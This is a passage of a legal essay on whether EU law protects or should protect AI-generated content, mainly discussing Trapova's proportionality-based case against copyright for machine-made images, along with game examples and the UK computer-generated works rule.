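Her argument is convincing for many machine-learning systems, but it works less well for older procedural generation. If artists draw forty rooms and the software only decides their order, nobody can predict which dungeon a player will get, but every room is still the artists' work. Unpredictability alone therefore cannot defeat a developer's claim. With *No Man's Sky*, a court would have to ask how far the programmers' rules determine what a planet looks like, even though no programmer has seen most of the planets.

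An English judge favoured the developer in *Nova v Mazooma*, a case from the 2000s about the images a video game displays. He held that, so far as the frames on the screen were computer-generated, the programmer had made the necessary arrangements by devising the game's visual elements, rules and logic, and by writing the program. He was applying the British rule on computer-generated works, which has no equivalent in the EU's originality test.

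The player's claim is easiest to examine in *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure that Bonadio and Trapova use as a case study. The player types something under one of four functions ("do", "say", "story" or "see"), the AI responds, and they take turns until the player ends the story. Text entered under "do" and "say", such as "open the door", is often too simple and commonplace to be original. The "story" function allows longer and more intricate passages, which might be original.

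Even then, Farmaki says that Bonadio and Trapova would assess each case separately and allow a possible claim only in the particular phrase the player wrote. The player would not become the author of the AI's reply. Long replies also influence what the player writes next, and several people can play together, so it may be hard to say who contributed what. The "see" option sends the player's prompt to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the resulting picture raises the same problems as any other image made from a prompt.

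Many games' terms of service assign players' rights to the company, though the virtual worlds *Second Life* and *Decentraland* let users keep theirs. These terms matter only if there is a right to assign or keep. If neither the player nor the developer made the creative choices behind a generated landscape, the contract cannot create copyright in it, though it can still restrict how the player uses it.

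In *The copyright protection of AI-generated content in video games*, Ye (2025) writes that the copyright status of generated game content remains in dispute and that scholars have paid comparatively little attention to games as complex, integrated works. This complexity probably helps developers in practice. Someone who copies a whole game usually also copies characters, music and code that people made, so the developer can sue over those without proving that anyone authored the generated terrain.

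## Whether the EU should extend copyright to machine-learning outputs

EU copyright does not protect a picture that no person's creative choices have shaped, but the EU could change the law to protect it. Trapova argues against this in the fifth chapter of her thesis and in an article that was due to appear in the *European Law Review* in April 2023. She summarised the article that February in *Copyright for AI-generated works* (Trapova, 2023). She asks whether the EU has the power to extend copyright and what it would have to show first, whereas much of the earlier debate was about what copyright is for.

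### The power to legislate

Under the principle of conferral, the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power to do so. Copyright is partly about culture, but Article 167 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU only coordinate and support national cultural policies. It rules out harmonising national laws, which a directive protecting machine-made pictures in every member state would do.

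The EU therefore relies on Article 114, which allows it to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. By Trapova's count in 2023, all thirteen copyright directives and three copyright regulations had this legal basis. She mentions in her thesis that Article 118 would let the EU unify copyright law altogether, but the EU has never managed to do so.

A law under Article 114 must remove obstacles to free movement or appreciable distortions of competition. It may also serve culture or public health, but its economic purpose cannot be incidental. The Court of Justice relied on limits of this kind in *Tobacco Advertising* (2000), when it struck down a directive banning most tobacco advertising. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, would therefore have to show a problem in the market between member states, not just that AI companies wanted copyright in their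 images or that artists would benefit from it.

Trapova thinks the EU has interpreted this power too generously. On a broad reading, almost any difference between national laws counts as an obstacle, and the market is complete only when every difference is gone. Following the EU law scholar Gareth Davies, she argues that identical laws would not put businesses on equal terms, because countries would still differ in funding, infrastructure costs and skilled workers. She also dislikes piecemeal harmonisation that follows lobbying, and gives the press publishers' right of 2019 as an example.

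Trapova calls her alternative a "balanced internal market". She argues that the EU should harmonise only on the basis of evidence, after consultation and no further than necessary. It should also consider four interests identified by the copyright scholar Ana Ramalho: national cultures, creators, end users and the competitiveness of EU industry. Trapova would rather a law served all four to some extent than one or two very well. She warns that a law built around the AI industry's concerns would serve only industrial competitiveness.

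### The case for protection

Supporters of protection argue that the market will fail without it. In one version of this argument, investors may not recover the cost of developing a machine-learning system if anyone may copy its output, so industries that rely on such output would produce too little of it.

The other version is about human artists. Suppose a hotel wants a picture of a beach for its website. It needs a photographer's permission to use a photograph, but it can use an unprotected machine-made picture without asking anyone, so it will probably choose that. AI systems generate pictures in seconds and could take over the market for works of low creativity, where many artists apparently make their living. Copyright would reduce the advantage of machine-made pictures, because the hotel would need permission to use them too.

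This second argument has become stronger since Trapova wrote her thesis. In its *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament's legal affairs committee writes that generative AI "competes directly with the work of creators" and may lead them to disengage. Geiger (2024), in *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI*, also expects many human authors to face this competition and suggests that creators will need new forms of payment.

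But the two arguments are hard to reconcile. If free machine-made pictures are flooding the market, people are already making them without the incentive of copyright. Trapova and Mezei found something similar in newsrooms, where speed and wider coverage seemed to be incentive enough. Copyright would also do little to prevent undercutting. It would stop the hotel copying another company's beach picture, but the hotel could still generate its own for almost nothing.

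### Evidence and consultation

Trapova's main objection is that nobody has shown the market is failing. In its 2015 Better Regulation Agenda, the Commission promised to assess the effects of new laws in advance and to listen to the people they would affect. A protocol to the EU treaties also requires the Commission to consult widely. When a 2020 European Parliament report on AI and intellectual property called for thorough impact assessments to follow up on legislation, Trapova replied that the assessments should come before legislation.

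In *Copyright for AI-generated works*, a 2023 summary published by Wolters Kluwer, Trapova complained that the EU had not carried out any EU-wide impact assessment on whether machine learning required harmonised copyright rules. She called the supporters' assumption "borderline speculation". The UK had recently consulted the public about protecting AI-generated works, but the EU had not. She worried that lawmakers would hear mainly from the companies that lobbied hardest. Her thesis points out that software developers hope to be among the copyright owners.

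*Generative AI and Copyright*, Lucchi's July 2025 study for the European Parliament, considers the uncertain status of AI-generated content and the mismatch between AI training and the text and data mining exceptions. The law firm Jones Day (2025) thought the study pointed to possible copyright in some AI-assisted creations, which is a separate question from copyright in purely machine-made ones.

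But the study is not the impact assessment Trapova wanted. It offers only illustrative scenarios and does not measure how copyright in outputs would affect trade between member states. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Parliament publishes study on generative AI and copyright* describes the three scenarios. If the EU adopts the study's recommendations in full, creators get legal certainty and payment. Partial adoption leads to litigation and weak incentives, and inaction leads to the collapse of sustainable creative industries.

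The Commission's review of the 2019 copyright directive is closer to the procedure Trapova recommends. The European Commission's *Copyright in the DSM Directive* (2025) invited bids for a study to gather quantitative and qualitative information on how the directive works. In May 2026 the Commission opened a call for evidence on the directive and on a possible new copyright law, with a deadline of 25 June (*Commission seeks views for the review of EU copyright rules*, 2026). A proposal could follow in 2027, according to *European Commission Paves the Way for a New Reform*, a notice from OPI, the Greek copyright office.

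The Commission is mostly asking about other problems, though. *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists the four subjects of a further consultation that ran until 3 November: the use of protected works in AI, piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research. The questionnaire's section headings mention licensing, enforcement and AI imitations of performers, but not copyright in outputs. The subject is also absent from *Key Issues* (2026), a list of eight issues that the open-licensing organisation Creative Commons drew up for the consultation.

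Trapova's complaint about consultation is therefore out of date for AI and copyright in general. Her complaint about the missing impact assessment still seems to hold for outputs, but it matters less now because the Commission has not announced any plan to protect them. Some of the missing evidence may still come from a request the European Parliament (2026) made in March 2026. It asked the Commission for a thorough assessment, "without presupposing the need for legislative revision", of issues including AI-generated content that may replace human work.

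### A hypothetical directive on machine-made images

Suppose the Commission proposed a directive giving full-term copyright to purely machine-made images. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, but these images have no author, so the directive would have to name an owner, perhaps the person who requested the image, and count the 70 years from that person's death. If a 25-year-old generated an image in 2027 and died at 85, the copyright would last until 2157.

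The directive would first have to satisfy subsidiarity, which means the Commission would need to show that member states could not achieve the directive's aim well enough alone and that the EU could do better. This would probably be easy, because images cross borders online and only the EU can give all its members the same rule. If a third of the votes allocated to national parliaments went against the proposal, the Commission would have to review it but could still go ahead. Trapova does not expect subsidiarity to be much of an obstacle and says it has never caused difficulties for copyright legislation.

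Trapova expects more from proportionality, which she sums up as "let us not kill a fly with an elephant gun". The first stage, suitability, requires that the measure be capable of achieving its aim. She thinks copyright would be suitable only if leaving outputs in the public domain disturbed the internal market, or was about to. For example, the Commission might look for picture agencies that could not sell generated images abroad because national laws differed. When she wrote the thesis, she found no member state that had proposed or adopted new protection.

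Ireland is an awkward exception, since its copyright act of 2000 already covers computer-generated works. But if the Irish rule conflicts with the EU test of originality, as Trapova argues, the obvious remedy is to correct Irish law rather than extend the rule to other member states. The argument that protection would encourage investment is also weak, since a 2018 evaluation found that the directive behind the EU's database right had not done so.

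At the second stage, necessity, the Commission must show that no less restrictive measure would be equally suitable. Trapova thinks a copyright directive would have difficulty passing this test even if evidence of market failure emerged. A monopoly of 130 years is far longer than anyone needs to recover the cost of an image that took seconds to generate. A shorter right, or a right to payment without a power to forbid use, might be as effective. Developers may also already have copyright in their code and rights in their training databases.

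The last stage weighs the benefits against the harm to everyone else. One user could generate thousands of protected images in an afternoon, and they would all stay out of the public domain for several generations. Trapova fears a "tragedy of the anticommons", in which people underuse a resource because too many owners can forbid its use.

She also fears mass litigation. A company could generate millions of images, search them for one that resembles a competitor's work, and sue. Infringement in the EU does not require intent, so she thinks innocent artists could be liable. This overstates the danger, because copyright forbids copying, and an artist who independently makes a similar picture has not copied anything. But if the company's images were already online, the artist might have to pay lawyers to argue that there was no copying, and many would settle.

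On balance, the image directive looks disproportionate. Trapova's case is most convincing at the necessity stage because it does not depend on missing evidence there. Even a real market failure would hardly justify a copyright term of life plus 70 years.

### The British rule and a new neighbouring right

In the thesis, Trapova also considers less drastic options, including the British rule on computer-generated works, section 9(3) of the 1988 act, and a similar Irish rule. Trapova rejects both as models for the EU.

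Her main objection is that the British act defines computer-generated works as having no human author, which contradicts the EU test of originality. A post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog (2023) makes the same point about copyright more generally, calling such works "a contradiction in terms". Judges have rarely had to apply the British rule. On Trapova's reasoning, designing the game's images arguably made the programmer in *Nova v Mazooma* an ordinary author, who did not need the rule.

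The UK also withholds moral rights, such as the right to be named as author, from these works. Trapova takes this as a sign that the rule really rewards investment. She thinks the rule might be somewhat useful as a model for a neighbouring right, but only if there were a market failure to correct.

It is uncertain whether the UK will keep or repeal section 9(3). The UK's Intellectual Property Office reviewed the rule and recommended no change, arguing that any change would cause uncertainty. O'Callaghan (2024) finds this odd, since the office held the review because the law was unclear. In 2026 Knowledge Rights 21's *KR21 Pulse Survey*, a questionnaire mainly for libraries, reported that after two years of consulting on copyright and AI, the government had said it needed to consult further.

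Trapova also discusses two proposals for a new neighbouring right. Ramalho suggested a right for people who disseminate outputs, modelled on an existing right for those who first publish works that are out of copyright. Martin Senftleben and Laurens Buijtelaar suggested a right to fair payment but not to forbid use. The options differ greatly in how long protection would last.

| Option | Who would benefit | How long it lasts |
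|---|---|---|
| Full copyright | The owner named in the law | That person's life plus 70 years |
| UK rule | Whoever made the necessary arrangements | 50 years from the end of the year of creation |
| Irish rule | Whoever made the necessary arrangements | 70 years from the first lawful release |
| Ramalho's proposal (2017) | Whoever disseminates the output | 25 years from publication, if it follows its model |
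| Senftleben and Buijtelaar's proposal (2020) | Those who invest in the output | 2 years |

Trapova finds both proposals premature. A new right would burden users with another licence to obtain, and the EU finds intellectual property rights very hard to repeal once created. Courts would probably have to interpret the new right's vague terms case by case, so it might not give investors the certainty they wanted. She also doubts that a right limited to EU territory would work for images that anyone can see online. Senftleben and Buijtelaar themselves acknowledge that a full balancing of interests might favour leaving outputs in the public domain.

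These objections are weaker than the ones she makes to full copyright. A two-year right to payment would do much less damage to the public domain, and it would not require treating the output as if it had an author. Her own standard might permit such a right if there were good evidence of market failure.

### Whether the standard binds the legislator

Trapova admits that her safeguards may have little practical effect. Critics have called subsidiarity and proportionality "window dressing", and she quotes the EU law scholar Stephen Weatherill's view that the Court is likely to condemn only choices that "verge on the absurd". The Court might uphold even the image directive if the Commission attached an impact assessment with plausible reasons.

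Trapova replies that the principles should have more force in copyright because the field is complex and needs a delicate balance. This argument is unconvincing because courts usually give legislators more freedom when the choices are complex. She is more convincing when she suggests that proportionality can help to adjust the details of a law before anyone challenges it.

Some parts of her standard only advise the legislator. The Better Regulation Agenda is a policy, and it requires the Commission to explain publicly any decision to act without an impact assessment. The balanced internal market is Trapova's view of how the EU should use Article 114, and no court has to adopt it. Subsidiarity and proportionality do bind the EU, but the Court applies them leniently.

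The conditions in Article 114 are probably the strongest legal limit, as *Tobacco Advertising* shows. But this limit could weaken quickly. Trapova accepts that a member state might create the obstacle Article 114 requires by legislating alone. If Spain gave copyright to machine-made images, for example, the Commission could argue that the internal market needed a common rule, though that rule could equally deny them copyright throughout the EU.

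The Court of Justice is unlikely to extend protection on its own. Trapova points out that in 2019 it refused to add exceptions to a closed list in copyright legislation, and she argues that only the legislator could remove the requirement of a human author. She thinks that even if it did, member states would breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which protects works for the benefit of their authors.

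For now, politics is a bigger obstacle to protection than any of these rules. In 2021 Trapova thought that recent European Parliament papers favoured copyright in outputs. Whether or not that was a fair reading, the Parliament insisted in its March 2026 resolution that fully AI-generated content that fails the existing criteria "should remain ineligible for copyright protection". The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*.

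The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) does not address that paragraph, and the resolution does not bind the Commission. But a directive under Article 114 needs the Parliament's approval.
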